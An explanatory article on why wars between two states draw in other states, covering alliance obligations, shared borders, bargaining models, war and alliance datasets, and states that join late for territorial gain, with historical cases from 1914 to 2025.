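# How wars between two parties spread: alliances, opportunism, borders and networks

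## What it means for a war between two states to spread

Most wars between states begin as a fight between two governments, and more than half of them end that way too. In the rest, neighbors, allies and sometimes distant powers join the fighting. A few wars, such as the First World War, have come to include most of the strongest states of the day. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, 1914. *Contagion and War*, by the political scientist Vasquez, lists fourteen pairs of states at war a month later and forty-four by the end of 1917, leaving aside several minor participants.

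Researchers use the term militarized interstate dispute for an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. *Multiparty Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816–1992* (2010) covers 1,663 such disputes, of which only 260 had more than two parties, not counting states that joined after a war had begun. Multiparty disputes were more likely to become wars. If late joiners are counted, about 16 percent of multiparty disputes became wars, compared with about 3.5 percent of disputes between two states. Without late joiners, the multiparty figure falls to about 12 percent. Ten disputes between two states became wars that other states joined after the first day.

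Governments have found it hard to tell in advance which wars will spread. Shirkey points out in *Which Wars Spread?* that when Russia invaded the Ottoman Empire in 1853, its leaders hoped for a more limited war than the Crimean War became. He adds that the largest wars have often grown out of wars that their initiators expected to stay small.

### Terms

A dyadic war has one party on each side. A multiparty war has at least three parties. A systemic war is a multiparty war that involves most of the great powers of its time, meaning the few states strong enough to fight well beyond their own region. Many scholars use "general war" to mean much the same thing, but they disagree, even in hindsight, about which wars qualify. Shirkey doesn't count the Crimean War or the Gulf War of 1990–91 as general, though both drew in outside states.

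A joiner is a party that enters a war already under way. It may do so against its will. For example, the United States entered the Second World War because Japan attacked it at Pearl Harbor. Expansion is the entry of joiners into an ongoing war. Contagion is broader and occurs when one party's war raises the chance that another party goes to war, either by joining the first war or by starting a separate one. If a state invades its neighbor because the neighbor's protector is busy fighting elsewhere, that is contagion without expansion, since the protector's own war has gained no new party. Localization means confining a war to the parties that began it.

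### What allies promise one another

In everyday speech, "ally" means any friendly country, but researchers who study war use it only for states that have signed a binding treaty on military cooperation. Williams notes in *Alliances and War* that Israel is not an ally of the United States by this definition, because the two have no formal military treaty in force.

An alliance obligation is a state's written promise about what it will do if its ally is at war, and there are four kinds. A defensive obligation commits a state to fight if someone attacks its ally. An offensive obligation commits it to fight alongside its ally even when nobody has attacked either of them; such pacts have been rare. A neutrality obligation commits it only to stay out, and in particular not to help its ally's enemy. A consultation obligation commits the parties to talk in a crisis, with the aim of coordinating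 their actions. Many treaties also contain a non-aggression promise, which covers how the signatories treat each other and gives neither a duty in the other's wars.

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the best-known defensive clause, commits NATO members to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, according to the Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained*. A defensive clause applies when someone attacks a member, but not when the member starts the war. The South Dakota Humanities Council's *Does a President's War of Choice Obligate Treaty Partners to Join* traces this reading to 1793, when President Washington proclaimed neutrality in a war that France had initiated with Britain, although the United States had signed a treaty of alliance with France in 1778. Alexander Hamilton defended the proclamation as consistent with the treaty. Even when an attack has plainly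 occurred, a treaty's text may leave a government some choice. The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy finds that the mutual defense treaties of the Indo-Pacific are ambiguous about what help the parties owe and which territory the promise covers.

### Why two states fight, and what a third one changes

War between two calculating governments is a puzzle, because fighting destroys things that both of them value. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the first would win a war six times in ten, and the war would do each side damage worth 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to the first state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the second (40 minus 10), so both would be better off with any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70. The bargaining model of war, which political scientists usually trace to a 1995 article by James Fearon, offers two standard explanations for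 why they might fight anyway. The first is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both, so the two may misjudge what the other would accept. The second is a commitment problem. A state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is stronger, and its rival may prefer fighting now to accepting worse terms later.

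A third state's entry changes each side's chance of winning, the losses from fighting and what is in dispute. In the example, a third state that joins the second state's side might cut the first state's chance of winning from six in ten to three in ten. If both governments foresee this, they can still settle on terms that give the first state between 20 and 40. They may fail to settle if they disagree about what the third state will do. If the first state expects it to stay out while the second is sure of its help, the first will demand at least 50 and the second will concede no more than 40, so no bargain satisfies both. The third state also has its own claims, which the original two must meet from the same territory or add to the dispute.

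Expectations about joiners affect whether a war starts at all. Ruggiero (2023) makes them central to his account in *What Makes a World War?*, where both the size of a war and the incentive to start it depend on who the parties think will join. An outsider sometimes decides in advance, as Russia did when it resolved to join Austria against Prussia before the Seven Years War broke out in 1756. *When and how many*, an article on third parties in interstate wars, argues that states joining later bring new issues and make the balance of forces harder to judge, so that the belligerents need more fighting, and more deaths, to reach a settlement.

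Scholars disagree about whether the bargaining model is enough to explain why wars spread. Some argue that a state decides to join a war by the same calculation that leads others to start one, so its entry is a second breakdown of peace, between the joiner and one of the belligerents. Vasquez and others hold that the spread of war needs its own explanation. Shirkey tries to reconcile the two positions by arguing that wars caused by commitment problems attract more joiners. In his account, the belligerents in these wars pursue larger aims, which threaten bystanders and also leave more spoils to offer them.

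His test uses 79 wars for which he could measure how far the balance of capabilities between the main opponents had shifted over the five years ending the year before the war. For a remote minor power, a shift one standard deviation larger than average raises the estimated chance of joining a given war from 0.07 to 0.12 percent. For a great power bordering the fighting before 1945, the chance rises from about 33 to 45 percent. The pattern fits his argument, but the measure is rough because it captures past shifts, whereas the theory concerns shifts that leaders expected. Gaps in the data also excluded most wars of newly independent states.

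### How researchers count wars and alliances

Much of the statistical work on this subject uses data from the Correlates of War Project, an academic project that lists wars since 1816 by fixed rules. *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (Sarkees, 2023) sets out the rules for wars between states. The combat must be sustained and kill at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months, and both sides must have armed forces capable of effective resistance, which excludes massacres. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. The list has a row for each participant, with the dates it entered and left the fighting, whether it initiated the war, the region where it fought, the outcome and its battle deaths. Because each state has its own entry date, researchers can distinguish states that joined later from the original parties.

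The rules have some odd consequences for the study of how wars spread. Brazil declared war on Germany in October 1917 but fought too little to count as a participant, and Denmark, which Germany occupied in 1940, lost too few soldiers to count. Angola is listed as a joiner in the war of 1975–76 over its own government, because its Cuban allies entered combat a few days before its own troops did. When an outside state enters a civil war and takes over most of the fighting, the project's coders record the end of the civil war and the start of an interstate war, so one conflict that spread can appear as two.

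The term "dyadic war" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* includes a version that splits each war into pairs of opponents and counts the fighting between any two states as a dyadic war, even if it is a small part of a much larger war. The First World War contains many dyadic wars in this sense. In the stricter sense, a dyadic war has only one party on each side, and the First World War stopped meeting that definition within a week.

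From the project's data Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, calculate that 40 percent of the wars between 1823 and 2003 with more than 1,000 casualties involved more than two countries. Multiparty wars are thus a minority, but a large one, and far more common among wars than multiparty disputes are among disputes. The number of cases is small all the same. The complete list holds ninety-five interstate wars, so the 40 percent stands for fewer than forty. (Jackson and Nei's introduction gives ninety-five as the number of wars with three or more countries on at least one side, which cannot be right if the whole list is that long.)

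The entries are open to dispute. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, reapplied the project's own criteria and concluded that more than 30 percent of the wars needed at least one correction to whether they belonged on the list, who took part, who began them or how they ended. Changing the participants in a few wars could noticeably alter the 40 percent figure. That figure also combines wars that grew with wars that had three or more parties from the first day, so entry dates are a better measure of growth. Shirkey counts 99 cases of a state entering an interstate war after its outbreak (a second tally in the same article, split at 1946, adds up to 104). Only 27 of the 99 came within the first thirty days, so most joiners had at least a month to watch the war before entering.

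The main source on alliances is the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project, which covers military alliance agreements that states signed between 1815 and 2018. According to the data catalogue of the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute in Gothenburg, ATOP records which of the four obligations described above each member took on, and adds non-aggression as a fifth. The Correlates of War Project keeps a separate list with three broader classes, which its *Alliances (v3.03)* names as defense pacts, neutrality or non-aggression treaties, and ententes.

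Any claim about allies depends on which treaties the researcher counts as alliances. Jackson and Nei, for instance, count every ATOP treaty with a defensive, offensive or consultation clause, so a partner that promised only to consult counts as much as one that promised to fight. By this broad definition, the average country had about 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and about 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. Alliances in the earlier period were also shorter-lived. Nearly a third of those in force in a given year were no longer in force five years later, compared with about one in twenty in the later period.

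### The routes by which wars spread

Vasquez distinguishes six processes of contagion in the First World War, and other conflicts have spread in further ways. An alliance can bring a state into a war because the state has promised to fight, or because its rivals expect it to fight and act first. A shared border puts a state within reach of the fighting and gives it a stake in who controls the neighbouring territory. Some governments wait until a war has weakened a rival or revealed a likely winner, then enter for territory or other gain. Belligerents sometimes attack a neutral state that lies in their way. Wars that began separately can merge when a party to one enters another. In a civil war, outside states may send troops to help the government or the rebels, and may end up fighting each other. A cyberattack on one country can spread to networks in countries outside the conflict.

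## How alliances and shared borders bring states into a war

Researchers have tested alliances and borders more often than any other route by which wars spread. Much of this work uses the distinction between opportunity and willingness that the political scientist Harvey Starr proposed in 1978. A state has the opportunity to join a war if it can reach the fighting, which depends on distance and its capacity to move forces. Its willingness depends on what its government expects to gain or lose by entering. Studies usually measure opportunity by shared borders and willingness by alliances. The two measures overlap, since a neighbor also has more reason to care who wins, and an ally may already have bases near the front.

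### What an alliance changes

A government that has promised to defend another state damages its reputation by staying out of the war, even if the territory under attack matters little to it. Its other partners may doubt its promises, and a rival may test it elsewhere. Alliances also create material stakes. A state may have stationed troops on its ally's soil or planned its own defense around the ally's army, so the ally's defeat would weaken it too.

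Governments tend to ally with states that share their enemies, so they would have some reason to help those states even without a treaty. Some of the connection between alliances and joining wars comes from these shared enemies. An ally's entry into a war therefore doesn't by itself show that it joined because of its treaty obligation.

A promise of help may also change how the state that receives it behaves. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (Campbell, 2019) reviews arguments for opposite effects. A government that wants to overturn the status quo may take more risks if it expects allies to bear some of the losses, which economists call moral hazard. The ally may then join the war out of loyalty, even if it has no interest of its own in it. But an ally can also threaten to stay out unless its partner accepts a reasonable settlement, which gives it some power to prevent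 the war.

### What a border changes

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a state's military strength declines with distance from home, because moving and supplying forces uses up resources. A neighbor can send troops by road or rail, while a distant state needs ships, aircraft and usually another country's bases. Few states other than great powers can afford these. By Shirkey's estimates, cited earlier, a great power bordering the fighting was more than four hundred times as likely as a remote minor power to join a given war before 1945.

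A border can also draw a state into a war because a belligerent wants to cross its territory, use its ports or deny them to the enemy. Vasquez treats attacks on states that are "in the way" as a separate process from the entry of territorial rivals. Shirkey expects such attacks mainly in wars that arise from commitment problems, because a government with very large aims has less reason to respect other states' neutrality.

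A shared border makes it easier for a state to join a neighbor's war, and a territorial dispute can give it a reason to do so. If two states both claim a province and one of them goes to war with a third state, the other may see a chance to take the province, or may fear that its rival will attack next if it wins.

Neighbors have fought most of the wars and militarized disputes on record. They differ from other pairs of states in how much they trade, whether they are allies, whether both are democracies and how evenly matched they are. In *Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict*, Reed and Chiba (2010) separated the effect of these differences from the effect of neighbors responding differently to the same conditions. Both contributed, but the difference in response accounted for most of the extra conflict between neighbors, so giving them the trade ties and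 alliances of distant states would remove only a minor part of it. The study covers conflict between pairs of states in general, so its findings apply to states joining a war only if joining is a new conflict between the joiner and one of the belligerents, as bargaining theorists hold.

### Comparing exposed states with unexposed ones

In early research on borders, Lewis Fry Richardson, who compared the spread of war to that of a disease, looked at whether states with more borders fought more wars. Counting borders could not show whether those states were fighting their neighbors or other states, or whether the neighbors had been at war first.

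Siverson and Starr (1990), in *Opportunity, Willingness, and the Diffusion of War*, applied the logic of a medical trial to the years 1816 to 1965. They took states that were at peace while a war was going on elsewhere and called having a neighbor or an ally in that war a "treatment". They then compared how often states with one or both treatments entered the war with how often states with neither did. Each treatment substantially raised the probability of entry, and the two together raised it most. A year later, their book *The Diffusion of War* developed the same argument at greater length and added a chapter on how quickly states join.

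The combined effect makes sense if a state needs both opportunity and willingness to join a war. A distant ally may want to help but be unable to, and a neighbor without commitments may see no reason to fight even if it could. However, the comparison to a medical trial is limited, because a trial assigns treatment by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Governments choose their allies, often because they expect trouble, and the states with the most allies and the most neighbors at war may differ from the rest in many other ways.

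Even a substantial increase in the chance that a state joins a particular war can leave most states at peace, because the baseline chance is so low. In an earlier study of nearly the same period, Siverson and Joel King found that a belligerent's allies came to its aid only about a quarter of the time. They still joined more often than states without an ally in the war, and their likelihood of joining rose with the number of their allies already fighting.

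### Whether a war can grow without alliances

Vasquez and Ashlea Rundlett make a stronger claim about alliances in *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars* (2016). They argue that a war would not grow beyond two parties without any alliance ties, and they tested this on wars between states from 1816 to 2007.

Alliances are a necessary condition for wars to spread if wars never spread without them. Oxygen is necessary for a fire, for example, though most rooms full of oxygen never burn. To test whether alliances are necessary, a researcher starts with the multiparty wars and counts how many spread without an alliance. To test whether alliances make wars likely to spread, the researcher starts with the wars that involved alliances and counts how many became multiparty. Either claim could be true even if the other is false.

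Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?*, a summary that also argues openly against NATO, reports that alliances preceded 91 percent of 35 multiparty wars and 58 percent of 55 wars between two states. The following table converts these percentages into numbers of wars.

| | Multiparty wars | Wars between two states | Share that were multiparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alliance | 32 | 32 | 50% |
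| No prior alliance | 3 | 23 | 12% |

An alliance is far from sufficient to make a war multiparty, since half the wars with a prior alliance had only two parties (top row). Three multiparty wars had no prior alliance (first column), which is why Vasquez and Rundlett call alliances a "virtual" necessary condition. Wars with a prior alliance were about 4.3 times as likely to be multiparty as wars without one (a relative risk of 32/64 divided by 3/26). Since the lower rate is based on only three multiparty wars, reclassifying two or three cases would change the ratio a good deal.

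Vasquez and Rundlett also find that alliances come closer to being necessary as wars get larger. According to Peace Science Digest, all but one of the 37 participants in the First World War and all participants in the Second had a prior alliance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when nearly every state has an alliance, nearly every participant in a large war will have one, whatever brought it in. Rivalries preceded two-thirds of multiparty wars, and about 60 percent of participants shared a border with another participant, so neither rivalry nor a shared border was necessary, though both could still raise the chance of joining.

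A prior alliance may also have little to do with why a state fought. In the Korean War, for example, the United Nations Security Council asked all UN members to help the South, and NATO's treaty did not cover Korea. Peace Science Digest cites the war as a case in which the United States drew 17 NATO members into the fighting, but NATO had only 12 members when the war began in 1950.

### When states join, and on which side

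An alliance with one belligerent should make a state more likely to join that side and less likely to join the other. These two effects may partly cancel in a statistical model that only predicts whether a state joined. Joyce, Ghosn and Bayer (2013), in *When and Whom to Join*, avoided this problem with a competing risks model of violent disputes between states from 1816 to 2001. At each point in a dispute, every outside state could join the initiator, join the target or stay out. The model estimates a separate rate of joining each side and allows the effect of an alliance or a border to change as the dispute goes on. Joyce, Ghosn and Bayer report that models that ignore the choice of side can give misleading results.

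Their data also show that few states are realistic joiners. Their main analysis included only major powers and states near the fighting, which left about 40 percent of all possible combinations of an outside state and two opponents. This excluded only 54 cases of joining, 24 on the initiator's side and 30 on the target's, so they infer that neighbors and major powers do most of the joining.

States that enter a war in its first weeks may have different reasons from those that enter years later. Some early joiners have already decided to enter before the fighting begins. Shirkey's examples are Russia in the Seven Years War, France in the 1859 war over Italian unification, Italy in the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, and Britain and France in the Suez war of 1956. In a 2010 article on the timing of conflict expansion, Molly Melin and Michael Koch were among those who found that the reliability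 of allies differs between early and late entry. A study that treats early and late joiners as one group may therefore describe both inaccurately.

Events during a war can also change an ally's decision, and a belligerent can sometimes keep its enemy's partners out by limiting its aims. In 1973 Israel drove Syrian forces back and then halted about 25 miles from Damascus, the capital of a Soviet partner. Israeli artillery could threaten the city from there, but Israel did not take it, and the Soviet Union did not enter the war.

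Shirkey argues that wars arising from commitment problems attract more joiners, partly because the belligerents' aims are larger. Victory in such a war can change the regional balance of power and leave a third state with the same fear of future weakness that started the war. These wars also tend to last longer, which gives outsiders more time to join. Shirkey suggests that the effect could appear in the first month, because outsiders could already see the shift in power before the war, but he thinks it equally possible that the effect is stronger later. The pattern has exceptions. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Iran–Iraq War arose from commitment problems but stayed between two states, while the Gulf War drew in many states without having such a cause.

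### Do alliances prevent more wars than they widen?

All these studies begin with a war or violent dispute already under way, so they leave out any wars that alliances prevented. Brett Ashley Leeds examined deterrence in a 2003 article, *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* She reasoned that an aggressor usually prefers to face one opponent, so it should hesitate to attack a state whose allies have promised to fight. She found that states with defensive commitments from others were less often the targets of militarized disputes. Disputes were more likely when other states had promised to join a potential attacker or to stay neutral while it fought.

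The chance of a multiparty war is the chance that a war begins multiplied by the chance that it spreads. Alliances might make wars less likely to begin but more likely to spread. If the ratio of 4.3 worked out above were entirely the effect of alliances, they would have to prevent about 77 percent of wars to leave the number of multiparty wars unchanged. Their true effect on spreading is probably smaller, since the states that form alliances would be more likely to fight together even without them, so alliances would need to prevent fewer wars to offset it.

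Deterrence also distorts the evidence on whether allies keep their word. When reliable allies deter more attacks, they are involved in a smaller share of the wars that do occur, so allies in general look less reliable. In a hypothetical group of 100 threatened states, each has a protector, and 80 of the protectors would fight. The states making the threats can guess fairly well which protectors those are, so they attack only 5 of the 80 states with reliable protectors but 15 of the other 20. A researcher who studied the resulting 20 wars would find that protectors fought in only a quarter of them, although 80 of the 100 promises were sound.

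Expectations about who will join a war also affect its size. Ruggiero jointly estimates states' decisions to attack and to join, using disputes from 1816 to 2014. He finds that economic ties between countries make potential joiners more peaceful, which keeps wars smaller but encourages more attacks. He also finds that outsiders tend to join the stronger side. His model implies that China is becoming less willing to fight over Taiwan, because American opposition has become more likely and Russian support less likely.

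A second difficulty is that governments seek allies when they expect a war. In April 1866 Prussia and Italy signed an alliance that would lapse unless Prussia went to war with Austria within three months. Prussia did so, and Italy fought alongside it. A data set would show an alliance followed by a multiparty war, but the two states formed the alliance because of the planned war.

Campbell tries to correct for this in an unreviewed manuscript. He jointly estimates whether a state has a relevant defensive alliance and whether another state starts a dispute with it, which allows for influences on both that he can't measure, such as a rival's hostile intentions. With this correction, he finds that alliances neither deter nor provoke attacks. The result depends on his having found a variable that affects whether states form alliances but affects conflict only through them, and such variables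 are rare in international politics. Even if alliances have no average effect on whether disputes start, they could still make the resulting wars larger.

Published work has not settled whether alliances deter war. Michael Kenwick, Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the deterrence finding in 2015, and Leeds and Jesse Johnson defended it in 2017. The finding that allies join wars more often than other states is better supported than any estimate of how many wars alliances prevent.

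### How often allies keep their promises

Siverson and King's estimate that allies helped about a quarter of the time came from treating all alliances alike. They counted a state as failing its ally if it did not fight, even if it had promised only to consult or to remain neutral. In 2000, Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell went back to the treaties and checked, for each war, whether the specific obligation applied and whether the state had done what it promised. They found that states kept their commitments 74.5 percent of the time in the period up to 1944.

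In 2018, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann repeated an earlier study of how often states honor their alliance commitments, using data through 2003, and found a rate of about 50 percent. States had honored 66 percent of their commitments before 1945 but only 22 percent afterward. They kept 78 percent of neutrality agreements and 74 percent of offensive pacts, but only 41 percent of defense pacts, the type most people have in mind when they worry about alliances spreading a war.

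The fall after 1945 could mean that governments take their promises less seriously, or that deterrence has improved. If nobody attacks the states with the firmest guarantees, such as those under American or Soviet nuclear protection, mainly the weaker promises will be tested in war. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Leeds found in another 2003 article that states were more likely to break a promise if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed, which suggests that old treaties may be poor guides to who will fight.

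### Allies in recent wars

Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defense treaty in June 2024, more than two years after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty commits each to give military help without delay if an armed invasion puts the other in a state of war. Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region in August, and about 11,000 North Korean troops arrived in Russia that autumn. When North Korea acknowledged the deployment in April 2025, it cited the treaty. The two governments had applied a defensive clause to fighting on Russian soil in a war that Russia had started. The troops were in combat before the treaty took legal effect in December 2024, so the formal obligation can't have been the whole reason for sending them. North Korea also received payment and military technology, and the next section discusses such motives of gain.

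Russia's older allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, the alliance of former Soviet states that Russia leads, did not send armies to fight Ukraine in 2024 or 2025, although one of them, Belarus, had let Russian forces invade from its territory in 2022. Most studies of how states join wars would probably classify these states as allies that stayed out, and North Korea as a joiner without a prior alliance.

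The twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 showed even more clearly that a treaty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to enter a war. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Iran that January, but had promised only not to help an aggressor against Iran. It condemned the attacks and stayed out, which was consistent with the treaty. The United States has no defense treaty with Israel, but it bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22.

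Saudi Arabia and Pakistan agreed in September 2025 to treat aggression against either as aggression against both. Less than a month later Pakistan was fighting Taliban forces along its border with Afghanistan. Saudi Arabia called for restraint and did not join the fighting. Qatar and Turkey brokered a ceasefire on October 19.

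## Joining a war late for gain

A government that has not promised to join a war can wait while others fight, and it can ask for something in return for joining. Wolford's *The Politics of Military Coalitions* treats military cooperation as a transaction. A state that wants a partner has to compensate it for the burdens of fighting, perhaps with money, a share of the conquered territory or a say in strategy.

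### When entry pays

Suppose a neutral state is thinking about joining one side in a war. Let p be the chance that this side wins without the newcomer, and r the amount by which the newcomer's entry raises that chance. If its side wins, the newcomer receives spoils worth S. It also has a stake D in the result, meaning the benefit it would get from this side's victory even if it stayed neutral. Fighting costs c, and defeat brings a further loss L, such as territory that the victors take. Entering is better than staying out for good if

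(p + r)S + rD > c + (1 − p − r)L.

Only states that fight receive spoils, so the expected gain from spoils is proportional to the side's whole chance of victory. A state with a stake in one side's victory would benefit from that victory even if it stayed neutral, so the stake counts only in proportion to how much joining would raise the chance of victory. A weak state can therefore have a strong reason to fight for spoils even if its army would barely affect the result. Most potential joiners are weak in this sense. *When and Whom to Join* measured how much each outsider's capabilities would add to a belligerent's, and most of the values were close to zero.

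A neutral state can also wait for news before deciding. If W is the value of keeping the choice open, the state should enter now only if the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by more than W.

For example, suppose the spoils are worth 100, the stake 40, the cost of fighting 30 and the loss from defeat 80. The newcomer would raise its chosen side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected gain from entry is then 64 (60 from the spoils and 4 from the stake), and the expected cost is 62 (30 from fighting and 32 from possible defeat), so entry is worth 2 more than permanent neutrality. But a major battle is coming, which either side is equally likely to win. If the newcomer's chosen side won it, that side would need less help and offer less for it, and the rest of the war would cost less.

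| | Before the battle | After a victory | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the war without the newcomer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance with the newcomer | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Spoils offered | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Cost of fighting | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Value of entering | 2 | 38 | −52 |

A state that waits will join after a victory and gain 38, or stay out after a defeat and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 19 on average, much more than joining early. If the side it favors wins the battle and the war looks likely to end before another chance to join, waiting longer is worth nothing and the state should join at once.

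A neutral state that waits may find that the war has ended or the offer has lapsed. In this example, it should wait unless it thinks it has about a 90 percent chance of losing its opportunity after a victory. A belligerent that needs help before the battle would have to raise its offer above 128 or set a deadline that the neutral state believes.

Shirkey argues that unexpected events during a war lead states to join. Expected events should change little, since a government would have allowed for them when it chose neutrality. Neutrals may also profit from the war itself. *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) models a third party that continually gains or loses while the fighting lasts. An outsider that gains has less reason to help end the war.

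### Choosing a side

In a 1979 article, *Choosing Sides in Wars*, Michael Altfeld and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita explained an outsider's choice by comparing what it could expect from helping either belligerent or from staying neutral. In a simplified version of their account, the outsider places a value u₁ on a victory by the first belligerent and u₂ on a victory by the second. With its help, the first would win with probability q₁ and the second with probability q₂. Helping the first is then worth q₁u₁ + (1 − q₁)u₂, and helping the second is worth q₂u₂ + (1 − q₂)u₁. The difference between them is

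(q₁ + q₂ − 1)(u₁ − u₂).

The first bracket measures how much the outsider can affect the result, and it can't be negative unless the outsider's help harms the side it joins. The outsider therefore chooses a side based only on which victory it prefers, and the probabilities affect only whether helping is worthwhile. A state with these preferences would never help a side merely because it was winning. *War*, an essay on Bueno de Mesquita's 1981 book, explains that such a state might, however, fight beside an enemy if it likes their common opponent even less.

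Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita estimated a third party's preference over who wins from how similar its alliances were to those of each side. That measure suits a state with lasting friends and enemies better than one weighing offers from both sides. Promised spoils also differ from a preference over who wins, because the state receives them only if it fights. *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* allows for both motives by giving the third party a preference over who wins and, once it has taken sides, a separate preference for being on the winning side.

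Political scientists call joining the weaker side balancing and joining the stronger side bandwagoning. Stephen Walt defined bandwagoning more narrowly as aligning with the state that poses the greatest threat, and found it rare in his study of alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt's cases all involved threatened states, so they could not show how unthreatened states behave. He argued that states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get something they want.

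Schweller classifies states by how much they would sacrifice to extend their possessions compared with how much they would sacrifice to defend them. "Lions" are satisfied great powers that will sacrifice a great deal for defense and little for gain. "Wolves" want expansion enough to risk their own survival. "Jackals" also want to expand, but they value what they already have, so they follow a stronger state and try to share in its conquests. In the terms used above, a jackal puts a high value on both S and L, which makes waiting attractive. "Lambs" will sacrifice little for either defense or gain, and often join the stronger side out of fear.

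Gain and safety are hard to separate in practice. Schweller acknowledges that a jackal may want new territory partly to protect itself from the state it is following. A state seeking safety can also benefit from delay, which *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* includes among the considerations that shape responses to a rising power.

Schweller also claims that bandwagoning rarely requires sacrifices, whereas Wolford's account starts from the sacrifices that joining a war requires. Italy entered the First World War to gain territory and lost more than half a million soldiers, which supports Wolford on this point.

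### Offers and entries from 1914 to 1945

Japan entered the First World War on August 23, 1914, before it was clear who was winning. Britain had asked two weeks earlier for limited naval help against German armed merchant ships. It offered no territory, and its alliance with Japan did not clearly require Japan to fight. Japan's foreign minister, Kato Takaaki, nevertheless persuaded the cabinet to enter the war in full. Japan took Germany's islands in the northern Pacific, then captured the German-held port of Tsingtao in China that November.

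Liebel (2012), in *Endogenous Information and Inter-state War Expansion*, lists Japan among the joiners that are hard to explain, because it was thousands of miles from the European fighting. But Tsingtao was close to Japan, and Germany could not reinforce it, so Japan could expect to win there whatever happened in France. Keeping its gains would depend on the peace settlement, and Britain promised to support Japan's claims only in early 1917, when Britain wanted Japanese warships in the Mediterranean.

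Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it declared neutrality in August 1914, arguing that Austria-Hungary was the aggressor. It then bargained with both sides. Austria-Hungary reluctantly offered part of the Trentino, which was its own territory, while Britain, France and Russia could promise Austrian land without giving up any of theirs. In the Treaty of London of April 26, 1915, they promised Italy the Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste, Istria and part of Dalmatia, and Italy agreed to enter the war within a month. Less than a week later, Germany and Austria-Hungary broke through the Russian lines at Gorlice. Italy still declared war on Austria-Hungary on May 23, while the Russians were retreating.

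Bulgaria wanted Macedonia, most of which Serbia held. Serbia's allies could offer this land only by persuading Serbia to give it up, but Germany and Austria-Hungary were fighting Serbia and could offer it immediately. Bulgaria signed with them on September 6, 1915, a month after Russia lost Warsaw and while the Allied landing at Gallipoli was going badly. The agreement also promised Bulgaria land from Romania and Greece if either joined the other side. Bulgaria attacked Serbia in October, and by December the Serbian army had abandoned the country. Bulgaria had judged the military situation of 1915 correctly, but it lost the war three years later and had to give up territory.

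Romania bargained for two years before entering the First World War. Schweller attributes its entry to Russia's victory over Austria-Hungary in the summer of 1916. On August 17, Britain, France, Russia and Italy signed a treaty promising Romania Transylvania, Bukovina and the Banat, and Romania declared war on August 27. By then the Russian offensive was losing momentum. The Central Powers took Bucharest on December 6. Romania made a separate peace in May 1918, re-entered the war in November, the day before the armistice, and still obtained most of the promised land.

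Italy only partly fits the description of a state that joins a war without an obligation, because the Pact of Steel of May 1939 committed it to fight alongside Germany. Mussolini stayed out in September 1939, citing a lack of supplies, then declared war on France and Britain on June 10, 1940, four days before German troops entered Paris. Germany had not promised him specific territory, and the armistice with France gave Italy only a small occupation zone near the border. Italy remained at war with Britain and was on the weaker side after the United States entered the war.

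The Soviet Union agreed with its allies on what it would gain from fighting Japan six months before it entered the war there. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin promised to enter within two or three months of Germany's surrender. In return, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the Soviet Union would receive southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands, a naval base at Port Arthur and rights in Manchuria. The Soviet Union declared war on August 8, three months after the German surrender and two days after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Japan announced its surrender a week later, so any further delay risked missing the war.

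### Evidence from before the entry

A state's territorial gains do not prove that it fought for them, since a state that entered for safety might have taken the same land. Hindsight can also affect judgments about why a state joined. Schweller lists Japan's entry in 1914 and Italy's in 1915 under "piling on", which he defines as joining when the outcome is already settled, but neither government could have known the outcome at the time.

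A state can also enter a war in response to battlefield news because it is seeking safety. China entered the Korean War on the losing side in October 1950, after the landing at Incheon had reversed the fighting and United Nations forces were advancing toward its border. Judged by timing alone, its entry would look much like that of a state waiting for a favorable moment.

Stronger evidence comes from what governments wrote, demanded and prepared before they entered. Bargaining with both sides is one sign that a state is selling its help. Italy bargained this way in 1915, and its prime minister, Antonio Salandra, had named "sacred egoism" as the guide to its policy the previous October. On March 31, 1940, before Germany attacked France, Mussolini wrote to the king and his military chiefs that Italy could not stay neutral for the whole war but should delay its entry as long as it honorably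 could. This letter is better evidence than his famous remark about needing a few thousand dead to sit at the peace table, because the remark comes from Marshal Badoglio's postwar memoirs.

The terms a state negotiates for joining a war are limited evidence of its motives. The Yalta agreement records Stalin's conditions for entering the war against Japan, but Port Arthur and the Kurils also had military value, so the agreement doesn't distinguish a desire for gain from a concern for security. A government's estimate of the threat it faced, and its plans in case its demands were refused, would help to tell the two apart.

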